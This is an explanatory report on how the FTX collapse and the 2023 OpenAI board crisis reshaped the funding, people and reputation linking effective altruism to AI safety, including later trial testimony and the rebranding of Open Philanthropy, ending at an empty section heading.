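# How FTX's collapse and the OpenAI board crisis changed the ties between effective altruism and AI safety

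## What tied effective altruism to AI safety, and what did FTX's collapse do to those ties?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how time and money can do the most good. AI safety is research and policy work to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence; this report mainly covers work on catastrophic harm from advanced systems. During the 2010s, EA supplied much of the young field's money and many of its recruits. Two events then strained these ties. In November 2022, FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange founded by EA's best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, went bankrupt. A year later, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Two of the board's members had links to EA.

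### The connection in mid-2022

EA began in Oxford, where the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. According to Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, the idea was to calculate which causes save the most lives per dollar.

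MacAskill and Ord later pushed the movement toward longtermism, the view that protecting future generations is a key moral priority. If a trillion people could live after us and their lives count as much as ours, cutting the chance of human extinction by one in a million is worth a million lives in expectation, which few health programs could match. People who accept this argument look for existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. These usually include engineered pandemics, nuclear war and powerful AI that does not share human aims. Kahn (2022) noted in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research* that EA ranked these risks above climate change because it considered warming unlikely to wipe out everyone.

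The weak point of this argument is the one-in-a-million figure, because nobody can measure how much a research grant lowers the odds of extinction. A skeptic who puts the figure a thousand times lower ends up with different priorities. Many effective altruists stayed focused on global health or farm animals. People can also worry about AI without accepting longtermism if they expect dangerous systems within a few decades, since those systems could harm people alive today.

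Worry about AI is older than EA. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good wrote about a machine that could design better machines and surpass human intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, nine years before Giving What We Can was founded. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI partly out of the same concern. Kahn lists Musk, Altman and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian who made a fortune with Skype, as investors who shared EA's beliefs about AI without necessarily belonging to the movement. Universities did their own research on making models robust and understanding their internal workings. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites a very rough estimate that academia contributes about as much to AI safety as EA does, even after heavily discounting work that is only indirectly relevant.

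By mid-2022, effective altruism (EA) and AI safety shared funding, people, ideas and a label. Each of these ties could change without the others. For example, a researcher can live on an EA grant without calling herself an effective altruist, and a committed effective altruist can be paid by Google instead of an EA funder.

The money came mainly from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the grantmaker funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts its spending on AI safety from 2017 on at about $336 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which runs mainly on Tallinn's money, added about $53 million from 2019. AI safety received only about 12% of Open Philanthropy's giving, but the field had so few large donors that it could hardly do without the money.

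The people who linked EA to AI safety are harder to count. Kahn wrote that "a fair number" of researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Yudkowsky's institute believed in EA, or at least shared its view that AI might end in utopia or extinction. His wording doesn't separate people who called themselves effective altruists from those who only shared the ideas. The effective altruist label was an asset that summer. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* came out in August 2022, and monthly views of the movement's homepage rose from the usual 10,000–20,000 to about 50,000 in October.

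### How FTX's money reached the field

Bankman-Fried's career followed the EA doctrine of "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job and donating the earnings, on the theory that the money will do more good than working at a charity. According to FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), he set out on this plan at age 20, worked as a trader and then founded FTX. His resulting fortune was at one point worth more than $22 billion on paper.

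The Future Fund was the part of FTX's foundation that focused on humanity's long-term prospects. It opened in February 2022 with a plan to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion. Nick Beckstead, who had come from Open Philanthropy, led a team that included MacAskill, so people already established in effective altruism were directing the new donor's money.

In an unusual arrangement, the Future Fund gave more than 100 outsiders, whom it called regrantors, budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars each, and it usually approved their choices within 72 hours. It also received over 1,700 open applications in three weeks and funded 69 of them. Staff picked a further 25 projects, which were far larger on average. By the middle of the year, the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million across all its causes. AI accounted for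 76 of them and about $20 million, less than the $34 million that went to building EA itself. Regrantors had chosen 60 of the 76, at an average of under $200,000. For AI safety, the fund was mostly a source of small, quick grants to people and groups that might have waited months for money elsewhere.

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives a larger figure for AI safety, about $32 million. This is an outside estimate based on the fund's grants database from February to August, so it is not a share of the $132 million. Open Philanthropy, the main funder, spent an average of around $50 million a year on AI safety, and about $46 million in 2023. In roughly six months, the new fund had promised around two-thirds of what Open Philanthropy gave in a typical year, and it would have overtaken Open Philanthropy if it had kept up that pace.

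The fund's totals counted awards, not payments. The fund said it had awarded $160 million by September 1, according to Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*. Its notable grants included $7.5 million for Our World in Data, a research website, but the site's trustees looked into the donor and turned the money down.

Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic to build powerful models and study how to keep them under control. Bankman-Fried put $500 million into the company in late 2021 for a 13.5% stake, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026). This was most of a $580 million funding round. Whatever hopes about safety lay behind the money, it was an investment, because FTX received shares it could sell.

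Press coverage tended to blur the difference. The New York Times reported in *How the Collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried’s Crypto Empire Has Disrupted A.I* (2022) that Bankman-Fried and colleagues had spent more than $530 million to fight the dangers of AI. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a summary of that report, says the money went to more than 70 organizations. Excluding Anthropic, the others received about $30 million, including $1.5 million for Cornell University and $1.25 million for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit.

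### Bankruptcy, repayment and the Anthropic shares

In early November 2022, the news site CoinDesk reported on the close financial ties between FTX and Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and the run exposed an $8 billion shortfall in customer funds. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

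The Future Fund's team had resigned the day before the filing, according to Daily Nous' *Cryptocurrency Chaos Affects Academic Grants* (2022). In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and three colleagues said they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business behind the fund, and warned that the fund would probably fail to honor many of its commitments. Academics with AI projects, including some in philosophy departments, were among those left waiting.

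The loss of expected funding did more harm than the loss of grants. Organizations had planned around a donor that talked of giving up to a billion dollars a year, and longtermist causes may have lost hundreds of millions in expected annual funding. The Long-Term Future Fund, an EA fund whose typical AI safety grant is about $25,000, could have supported many of the small projects, but in 2023 it was short by about $450,000 a month.

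Money already spent was also at risk. US bankruptcy law lets an estate recover certain payments that a company made before it failed, so that the recipients do not gain at everyone else's expense. Gifts are vulnerable because the company got nothing of value in return. Recipients had to return many donations made after August 11, 2022, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. In October 2023, Nover reported in *Hard Numbers* on the estate's pursuit of FTX's altruistic donations. The headline figure was $6.5 million, which had gone to the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, settled by returning what FTX had given it in 2022. The estate had two years from the bankruptcy filing to bring such claims. EA Forum's *FTX collapse* collection includes a notice that this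 period had ended and a tip that organizations that returned money might qualify as creditors and get some of it back.

Anthropic did not have to return FTX's $500 million because the estate owned shares it could sell instead. In February 2024, Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024) estimated that the stake might sell for well over $2 billion. The estate sold most of the shares that spring for about $900 million and later the last 15 million for $452 million, both at $30 a share, according to Bitcoinist's *FTX Offloads Anthropic Shares In $450 Million Sale*. The total was only about $1.3 billion, though still more than two and a half times what FTX had paid. The buyers included the venture firm G Squared, the Ford Foundation, an investment vehicle linked to Abu Dhabi's Mubadala fund, and Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried had started out. By November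 2026, with Anthropic about to list on the stock market, Grigera Naón put the windfall from the shares at about $35 billion.

The loss therefore fell on people with small grants, for whom a few months' money could decide whether they stayed in the field. By far the largest sum FTX put into AI stayed in a company that went on to raise billions from others.

### Measuring the damage to EA

Few people outside EA connected it with FTX. Rethink Priorities, a research organization within EA, surveyed the US public before the collapse and again in February and March 2023. Few people had heard of EA, and about 99% of those who had did not mention FTX. It also surveyed students between November 2022 and February 2023, and of the 233 who had heard of EA, 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. Attitudes among people who had heard of EA stayed positive overall. The few who knew of both EA and FTX viewed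 EA less favorably, by about 1.5 standard deviations. That is a very large gap, but the estimate is uncertain because the group was so small. Attitudes stayed positive because most people did not know of the connection, so they could change if more people learned of it.

EA members took the collapse much harder. *FTX Community Response Survey Results* (Sleegers and Moss, 2023) reports a December 2022 survey of the community by Rethink Priorities and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Satisfaction with EA fell by between half a point and one point on a ten-point scale, to about 7.5. About 30% had substantially lost trust in EA's public figures or leaders, and 38% said they were less likely to associate with EA. One of the survey's researchers saw a fairly limited drop in morale. Others disagreed, and a commenter on *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA* called a loss of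 trust by one member in three "super high". Another commenter said that, in their experience, satisfaction questions like this only give results between about 7 and 9.5, so a fall of up to one point is a large part of the usual range.

What people did over the following year looks worse than what they told the survey.

| Measure | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| EA Newsletter subscribers | Gain of 289 a month, June 2020 to November 2022 | Loss of 153 a month, December 2022 to September 2023 |
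| Donors giving through EA Funds | Above the previous year in every month since 2017 | About 10% below the previous year in early 2023, about 20% below by September |
| Money given through EA Funds, January to September | 2022 as the baseline | 23% lower in 2023 |
| New Giving What We Can pledges | 2022 as the baseline | About 70% lower in 2023 |
| Monthly logged-in users of the EA Forum | Up 143% in the year to October 2022 | Flat in the year to August 2023 |

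Most of these series turn down at the same time, which makes FTX's collapse the likely main cause, though it can't explain the whole decline. MacAskill's book tour had raised interest just before the crash, so some decline was due anyway, and groups that lost FTX money had less to spend on recruiting. Giving What We Can also appears to have skipped its usual new-year pledge drive in 2023, although pledges stayed low in later months too.

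The figures that held up matter more for AI safety. 80,000 Hours, the EA charity that advises people on careers and steers many of them toward AI risk, saw no large effect in its own numbers, and EA's London conference drew more people in 2023 than in 2022. Pledges and newsletter sign-ups track attachment to the EA label and the habit of giving, but they are weak evidence of whether machine-learning graduates went to work on AI risk. The career figures suggest that EA remained a route into the field.

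### The charge in late 2022

The collapse gave critics of AI safety an opening. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for work on the harms of existing AI systems, argued in an essay for Wired that EA's money and ideology were setting the priorities of AI research. The essay was part of an older dispute between AI safety and AI ethics, which Kahn described as "increasingly entrenched and bitter". AI safety researchers focused on future systems that might destroy humanity, while AI ethics researchers studied problems already on record, such as racist and sexist outputs. Many in AI ethics thought that money for hypothetical dangers was money taken from real victims. Kahn partly agreed but saw no need for a split, since research into making a model do what people want should help with both kinds of problem.

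The charge is weak when applied to AI research as a whole. The US National Science Foundation alone spends about $1 billion a year on computer science, and Microsoft agreed in 2023 to put $10 billion into OpenAI, so a donor with $32 million to hand out does not set the field's agenda. But research on catastrophic AI risk is a small field, and a handful of like-minded funders largely decided which independent projects went ahead. The charge is strongest in the case of Anthropic, which trains powerful models of its own and got most of the money in one funding round from a donor acting on EA ideas. Anyone who thinks such models do harm now can fairly object that money provided in the name of safety helped to build one.

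Critics also called the movement narrow. Forlini reports that in the 2024 EA survey, 68.8% of respondents were male, 75% were white and 70% leaned left, with an average age of 32.4. That is narrow compared with any national population, but less unusual compared with computer science, which is also mostly male. The survey covers people who identify with EA and chose to answer, so it can't establish who works in AI safety. Kahn remarked, without giving a count, that the field's most prominent researchers were mostly white and male. Homogeneity doesn't make an argument about extinction wrong, but it does make a group more likely to overlook harms to other people, which was the ethics camp's original complaint.

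EA's leaders mostly answered a different accusation, that their philosophy had permitted the fraud. MacAskill wrote of his "utter rage" at Bankman-Fried and insisted that anyone who had deceived customers had abandoned the movement's principles, which forbid reasoning that the end justifies the means. Max Dalton, who ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, said much the same. But Kahn noted that the passages MacAskill cited from earlier EA writings argued against doing harm for the greater good partly because the bad publicity would hurt the cause more in the end. Someone who didn't expect to get caught could use the same reasoning to justify the harm. Moskovitz, whose money now mattered to AI safety more than ever, wrote more bluntly that EA had either encouraged the misconduct or supplied a convenient excuse for it, and that "either is bad".

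People who had worked with Bankman-Fried argued about him in the comments under the resignation letter. Kerry Vaughan, a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism who had broken with the movement, claimed that several EA leaders had known since 2018 of complaints about Bankman-Fried's conduct at Alameda, though not of any fraud at FTX. One former Alameda employee disputed parts of this account. Another, who had quit after clashing with Bankman-Fried, did not blame EA's ideas. This commenter recalled that he "seemed a lot more interested in power than in doing good", but cautioned readers to give that impression little weight.

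## Did effective altruism cause the firing of Sam Altman?

On the evidence now public, EA was not the main cause. Directors who fired Altman in November 2023 have since testified that they could no longer trust what he told them, and a director with no documented tie to EA wrote the case against him. Fear of advanced AI still played a part, because it made having a chief executive the board didn't trust a more serious problem. The public heard almost none of this at the time. FTX had collapsed a year earlier, and within three days of the firing commentators were blaming EA.

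### The board and its duty

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at everything, benefits all of humanity. The founders set out to raise $1 billion, but by 2019 they had learned that even this would not pay for training large models, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. They created a for-profit company, controlled by the non-profit, that could take investors' money.

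OpenAI's non-profit board could dismiss the chief executive of a company worth up to $90 billion, and the board's duty was to the mission, not to investors such as Microsoft. Most board members were meant to be independent, and OpenAI (2023) noted that the independent directors held no equity.

Six people sat on OpenAI's board in November 2023. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, had left the board in March.

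Platformer reported that Toner and McCauley had both worked in the EA movement. Toner also had a past association with Open Philanthropy. Platformer mentioned no such link for D'Angelo or Sutskever. Sutskever took the prospect of AGI very seriously, but an AI scientist could do so without EA's influence. Toner and McCauley held only two of the six board seats, so they could not have removed Altman alone.

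### From dismissal to return

On Friday, November 17, the board announced that Altman was leaving because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board expected Brockman to step down as chairman but keep his job at the company, but he quit in protest.

The explanations changed over the weekend. Sutskever told staff that removing Altman was necessary to ensure OpenAI built AGI that benefits everyone, which some took to mean that Altman had been moving too fast. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, then told staff that the decision had nothing to do with safety, security or finances and came from "a breakdown in communication". On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who was trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.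 Shear also denied that the board had fired Altman over a specific disagreement about safety, but he didn't give the reason. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, he threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing.

By Monday afternoon, more than 95% of employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman and Brockman returned. Microsoft offered the two men their own research division. Sutskever apologized for his role and signed the letter too. On Tuesday, November 21, the board agreed to rehire Altman. When OpenAI formally reinstated him on November 29, he wrote that Sutskever would not be on the board (Fortune, 2023). Toner and McCauley also left the board.

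### How EA got the blame

The charge against EA was in print before the crisis ended. Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, set Altman's firing beside the fall of FTX and pointed to the two directors' ties to the movement. He admitted that it was hard to know how much EA had contributed, but thought it "a safe bet" that the movement would become less popular. Others were surer. The tech writer James Ball opened a critique of OpenAI's structure with the heading "It all starts with effective altruism". Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, wrote that if this was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had destroyed $80 billion of value. ("Decel" is a jibe at people who want to slow technology down.)

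Some coverage blamed the firing on fear of AI catastrophe without using EA as an explanation. The Atlantic reported that Sutskever had led employees in chants of "Feel the AGI" and burned a wooden effigy that represented an AI with the wrong goals. Platformer was much more sympathetic to the directors, suggesting that they had reason to object when the head of a cautious non-profit was trying to raise billions for a chip company that might speed up AI. But it also linked the firing to the pace of AI development.

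The directors had left reporters knowing almost nothing about what Altman was supposed to have done, and these explanations filled the gap. Reporters did know that two of the directors had worked in EA and that the movement's most famous donor had turned out to be a fraudster. Sutskever's remark about AGI that benefits humanity was the closest anyone on the board had come to giving a motive, and it suggested a concern about safety.

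### OpenAI's review

After Altman's return, two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, formed a committee and chose the law firm WilmerHale to review the events, according to OpenAI (2023). The firm conducted dozens of interviews and went through more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the report.

WilmerHale attributed the firing to a loss of trust between the board and Altman. It found that the board had not fired him over concerns about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the speed of its work, or its finances. It also found that the board had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. The directors had the right to dismiss him, but in the firm's view his conduct did not require them to.

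This is the most direct evidence against the charge, though it comes from an interested party. OpenAI sells AI products and had a strong interest in a finding that their safety was never in question. The two committee members had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back. Shivon Zilis, a former director, later complained that the public never learned what the investigation had really found, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). She is not a neutral source either, as she is the mother of several of Elon Musk's children and was a witness for him against OpenAI. Still, parts of the summary favored the old board. WilmerHale concluded that the directors' public statement had given their reasons accurately, and Taylor told reporters that the directors had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation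 into his ouster* (2024).

The finding on safety is also narrower than it looks, because a director can think a product is safe and still want to dismiss an executive for misleading colleagues about whether it needed a safety check. Later testimony suggests that this came close to happening.

### Sutskever's memo

Musk, who had started a rival company, sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission. Because of the suit, people who had said little in public had to answer questions under oath. Sutskever gave a deposition on October 1, 2025, and part of it is public as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*.

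Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for the three independent directors. It opened by claiming that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying" and that he set his executives against one another. One or more of the directors, most likely D'Angelo, had asked for supporting screenshots. Sutskever sent the memo by a form of disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". He believed the right response was to fire Altman.

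He had been considering this for at least a year but waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Lawyers read him a line to that effect from a March 2025 article by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, and he agreed with it. He corrected another line, that he had expected employees to cheer, saying he had not expected them to feel strongly either way.

Most of the memo's examples that came up in the deposition were about management. For instance, Altman had told Sutskever and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run, and had failed to accept or reject demands from Dario Amodei, who was then at OpenAI. One example, which touched on safety, concerned what Altman had told Murati about whether the GPT-4 Turbo model needed to go before the company's internal safety board.

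The memo had serious weaknesses as evidence. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever hadn't checked her stories with the other people involved, and he admitted he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also called the board's process rushed and its members inexperienced.

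Sutskever still had a financial stake in OpenAI, which had grown in value since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. His confirmation that he had accused Altman of lying deserves more weight than his criticism of the process, because only the criticism suited OpenAI. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he stood by the account at trial the following May.

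In Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked questions that came close to blaming effective altruism for the firing. She asked about Toner's past at Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky's association with the same organization, and Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's link to Open Philanthropy. He did recall an October 2023 article in which Toner praised Anthropic while criticizing OpenAI. He thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he had supported removing her from the board.

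He also said that on the weekend after the firing, Anthropic and the board discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. He recalled Toner as the most supportive director but didn't know which side had contacted the other first. Practical obstacles ended the talks almost at once. According to Marketing AI Institute, Toner publicly denied setting up the call and disputed his claim that the other directors had favored a merger. The talks came after the dismissal, so they are weak evidence of why it happened, but they suggest that some directors cared more about who built AGI than about keeping OpenAI independent.

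### Testimony at the trial

Toner gave part of her account on a podcast in 2024, and the jury heard a fuller version in May 2026. She said the board fired Altman over a "pattern of behavior" related to "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", not a single event (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). She had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. Another main complaint, according to Field and Lopatto (2026), was that Altman had not been fully open about his interest in an OpenAI startup fund.

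Toner's article led to a separate complaint against Altman. He told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, but McCauley said she had never said so. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, the article implied some criticism of OpenAI's safety policy, but the apparent lie counted against Altman rather than that criticism.

McCauley said that Altman's behavior led to "repeated crisis events" and that a "culture of lying" spread as others copied him. She tied this to safety more openly than Toner did. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she doubted that the board was really overseeing the for-profit company at a time when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". OpenAI's structure worked only if its leaders kept the directors informed.

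Both women had reputations to defend, but people without their EA background supported much of their account. According to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026), Murati testified that Altman had not told the truth when he said that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. Murati now runs a competing company, but she wanted Altman reinstated in 2023 and criticized the board's process. Zilis said that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about hearing nothing before ChatGPT's release. Altman, who had the most to lose, rejected this account and told the court that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

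The trial may make safety look less important to the firing than it was. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman was untrustworthy, so they chose testimony about lies. Early on, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers warned them that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", as ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported. A director who had voted mainly out of fear of a future model would have had little chance to say so.

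No court has decided whether Altman misled the board. On May 18, 2026, the advisory jury in Musk's suit against OpenAI decided in under two hours that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed (Michigan Public, 2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the jury did not rule on the merits of his complaint.

### The remark about destroying the company

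The best-known evidence for an ideological motive is Toner's reported remark that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed would be "consistent with the mission". Sutskever testified in his deposition that she said this at a meeting after the firing, in reply to executives who told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would go against its mission. He was paraphrasing almost two years later, in answer to a question from OpenAI's lawyer, and he thought Toner's actual words were more direct.

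Such a remark from a director of an ordinary company would be a breach of duty, but OpenAI's board owed its duty to a mission. The company's charter, published in 2018, commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first, and to help that rival instead. Under those rules, closing OpenAI could be the right decision in some circumstances. Sutskever accepted this for "hypothetical extreme circumstances", but was sure that they did not exist in November 2023.

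He had good reason to think so. Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and Brockman, and nearly all the staff had threatened to leave. If OpenAI had collapsed, much of its research would probably have moved to a company with no non-profit board. Toner's remark fits the charter in principle, but it seems to have been a poor judgment of the situation that week. She also made it after the firing, in response to a threat, so it is weak evidence of why she had voted to dismiss Altman.

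### Ideology, honesty or both

The two directors without documented EA ties did much of the work behind the firing, which is hard to explain if EA ideology drove it. Sutskever wrote the memo and had wanted Altman gone for at least a year, since well before Toner published her article. D'Angelo probably asked for the evidence, and he was the only one of the four to keep his seat after Altman returned. OpenAI would be unlikely to have kept him if it had seen the firing as an EA plot.

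A dispute over Altman's honesty explains more of the firing than effective altruism does. It fits the board's statement on the day it fired him, WilmerHale's finding and the sworn accounts of people with very different interests. The complaints would also trouble a director who had never thought about human extinction. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that no non-profit board should accept a chief executive who withholds reliable information or falsely says that a safety review isn't needed. Musk's side paid him $1,500 an hour and he assumed that its version of the facts was true, but the standard he described is ordinary non-profit governance.

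Concerns about Altman's honesty don't fully explain the board's urgency, though. Many boards put up with a difficult founder whose company is growing fast. These directors believed that OpenAI might build technology that could do enormous harm, and that their oversight was one of the few checks on it. They would therefore worry far more if a chief executive misstated a safety rule than a marketing budget. The mixed reading, in which safety worries raised the stakes of a dispute about honesty, fits the evidence best. EA probably helped shape how seriously Toner and McCauley took those stakes, but Sutskever reached a similar view without any documented tie to the movement.

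### What the board could not do

The directors most associated with caution, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, lost their seats. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 along with three new directors: a former head of the Gates Foundation, a former Sony executive and the chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the directors who joined after the crisis lacked their predecessors' safety experience. OpenAI later disbanded her team, which prepared for the risks of AGI, and another that worked on keeping very capable AI under human control. Murati said the problems with Altman's management continued after his return.

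The directors had the legal power to fire Altman, but they could not run OpenAI without its employees, and Microsoft had offered those employees jobs. Altman later said of the board's power on a podcast that "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this a governance failure of its own, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*.

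A better-prepared board might not have failed. The directors never heard Altman's side, did not pull his personnel file and did not consult Microsoft or other investors. They then gave staff no reason to accept the decision. They acted this way partly because they distrusted Altman and feared he would talk his way out if he had any warning. Because of this secrecy, the directors had not shown employees any evidence that might have changed their minds when nearly all of them threatened to leave.

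## Who dropped the effective altruism label, and did the other ties weaken too?

Many people in AI safety stopped calling themselves effective altruists after 2022, and Anthropic's leaders now distance themselves from the term. EA funding for AI safety still grew. The largest EA-linked grantmaker doubled its commitments in 2025 and expected to nearly triple them in 2026. People also kept moving between EA organizations and AI companies. The intellectual tie may have weakened along with the label, though, because some newcomers to AI safety never learned the arguments that brought effective altruists into the field.

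### Anthropic

In 2025, Wired asked Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, about effective altruism. She said she was "not the expert" on it, did not identify with the terminology and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that EA was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has also distanced himself from effective altruism, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

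Critics on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, thought these answers were not fully candid, and they had plenty of evidence. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in January 2025. Dario Amodei, who had advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions, was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and Askell was the 67th. Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, three of EA's largest funders, were all early investors in Anthropic. In 2025, Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can in theory exercise significant control over the company.

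*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community and many from EA. The company now has more than 5,000 staff, so Askell's description probably fits today's Anthropic better than the one she joined. An employee who identifies as an effective altruist told the critics that EA influenced Anthropic far more than almost any other large company, but far less than an actual EA organization, which seems fair. Anthropic's leaders gave up the label, but the company remained tied to EA through money and people.

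### Open Philanthropy's new name

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025. The old name had never mentioned EA, and staff gave reasons for the change other than distancing the organization from the movement. For most of its history, it had worked as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), it wanted other donors to know that they could join. It had also largely given up the radical transparency that "Open" once referred to, such as publishing notes from nearly every conversation with experts. Outsiders also kept confusing it with better-known organizations. *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*, a staff member's post on the EA Forum, mentions journalists who thought Open Philanthropy was part of OpenAI.

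Figures support the explanation about donors. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied more than $100 million in 2024 and over twice that in 2025, according to chief executive Alexander Berger's announcement (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Berger didn't mention effective altruism by name, though he described choosing causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability, which is the standard EA method. The omission may have been deliberate, since the label might put off the new wealthy donors the organization is trying to attract. The organization was more direct with EA readers. In the Forum post, it answered "Nope" to the question of whether its relationship with EA would change, and promised to keep funding groups like the Centre for Effective Altruism.

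Coefficient Giving's AI budget has grown. The grantmaker committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. *AI safety funder bulletin* puts its total giving in 2025 at around $1 billion, which would make AI's share about a third. The earlier estimate for AI safety was 12%, though the two figures may not count the same grants.

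These are commitments, and some cover several years. Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, will receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will receive $68 million over three. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new group under Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. That is five times what the FTX Future Fund had promised to the whole AI safety field. Coefficient Giving attributes the increase mainly to the prospect that AI could transform the world within a few years. The increase began before the organization changed its name, so the new name is very unlikely to have caused it.

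### The Center for AI Safety

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has gone beyond avoiding the label. In "Suicidal Compassion", an essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers, he attacked utilitarianism, a moral theory with many followers in EA. It holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. On that view, if digital minds could be happier and far more numerous than people, a universe full of blissful AIs might be worth more than one with humans in it. Hendrycks warned that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to create such a universe.

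The argument works against someone who accepts every step of it, but many effective altruists don't. Some aren't utilitarians, and others limit what anyone may do for the greater good. Hendrycks rejects one reason some people give for caring about the far future, but he still shares the belief that did most to bring EA into AI, that advanced systems could wipe out humanity. The center also once took millions from FTX.

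The same magazine published a broader attack on November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argued that EA was too entangled with AI companies and too willing to let AI inherit the future, and called on humanists to lead instead. Williams's worry that the AI industry has too strong a hold on EA is nearly the reverse of Gebru's 2022 complaint that EA had too much power over AI research.

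Robinson's seat on the trust, Karnofsky's job and Moskovitz's investment all support the charge that EA and Anthropic are close. These ties give EA organizations reasons to go easy on Anthropic, even if nobody asks them to. The claim that EA wants to hand over the future is much harder to support, because the movement has no leader and no membership test. Some of Anthropic's strongest opponents also come from EA.

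### "EA-adjacent"

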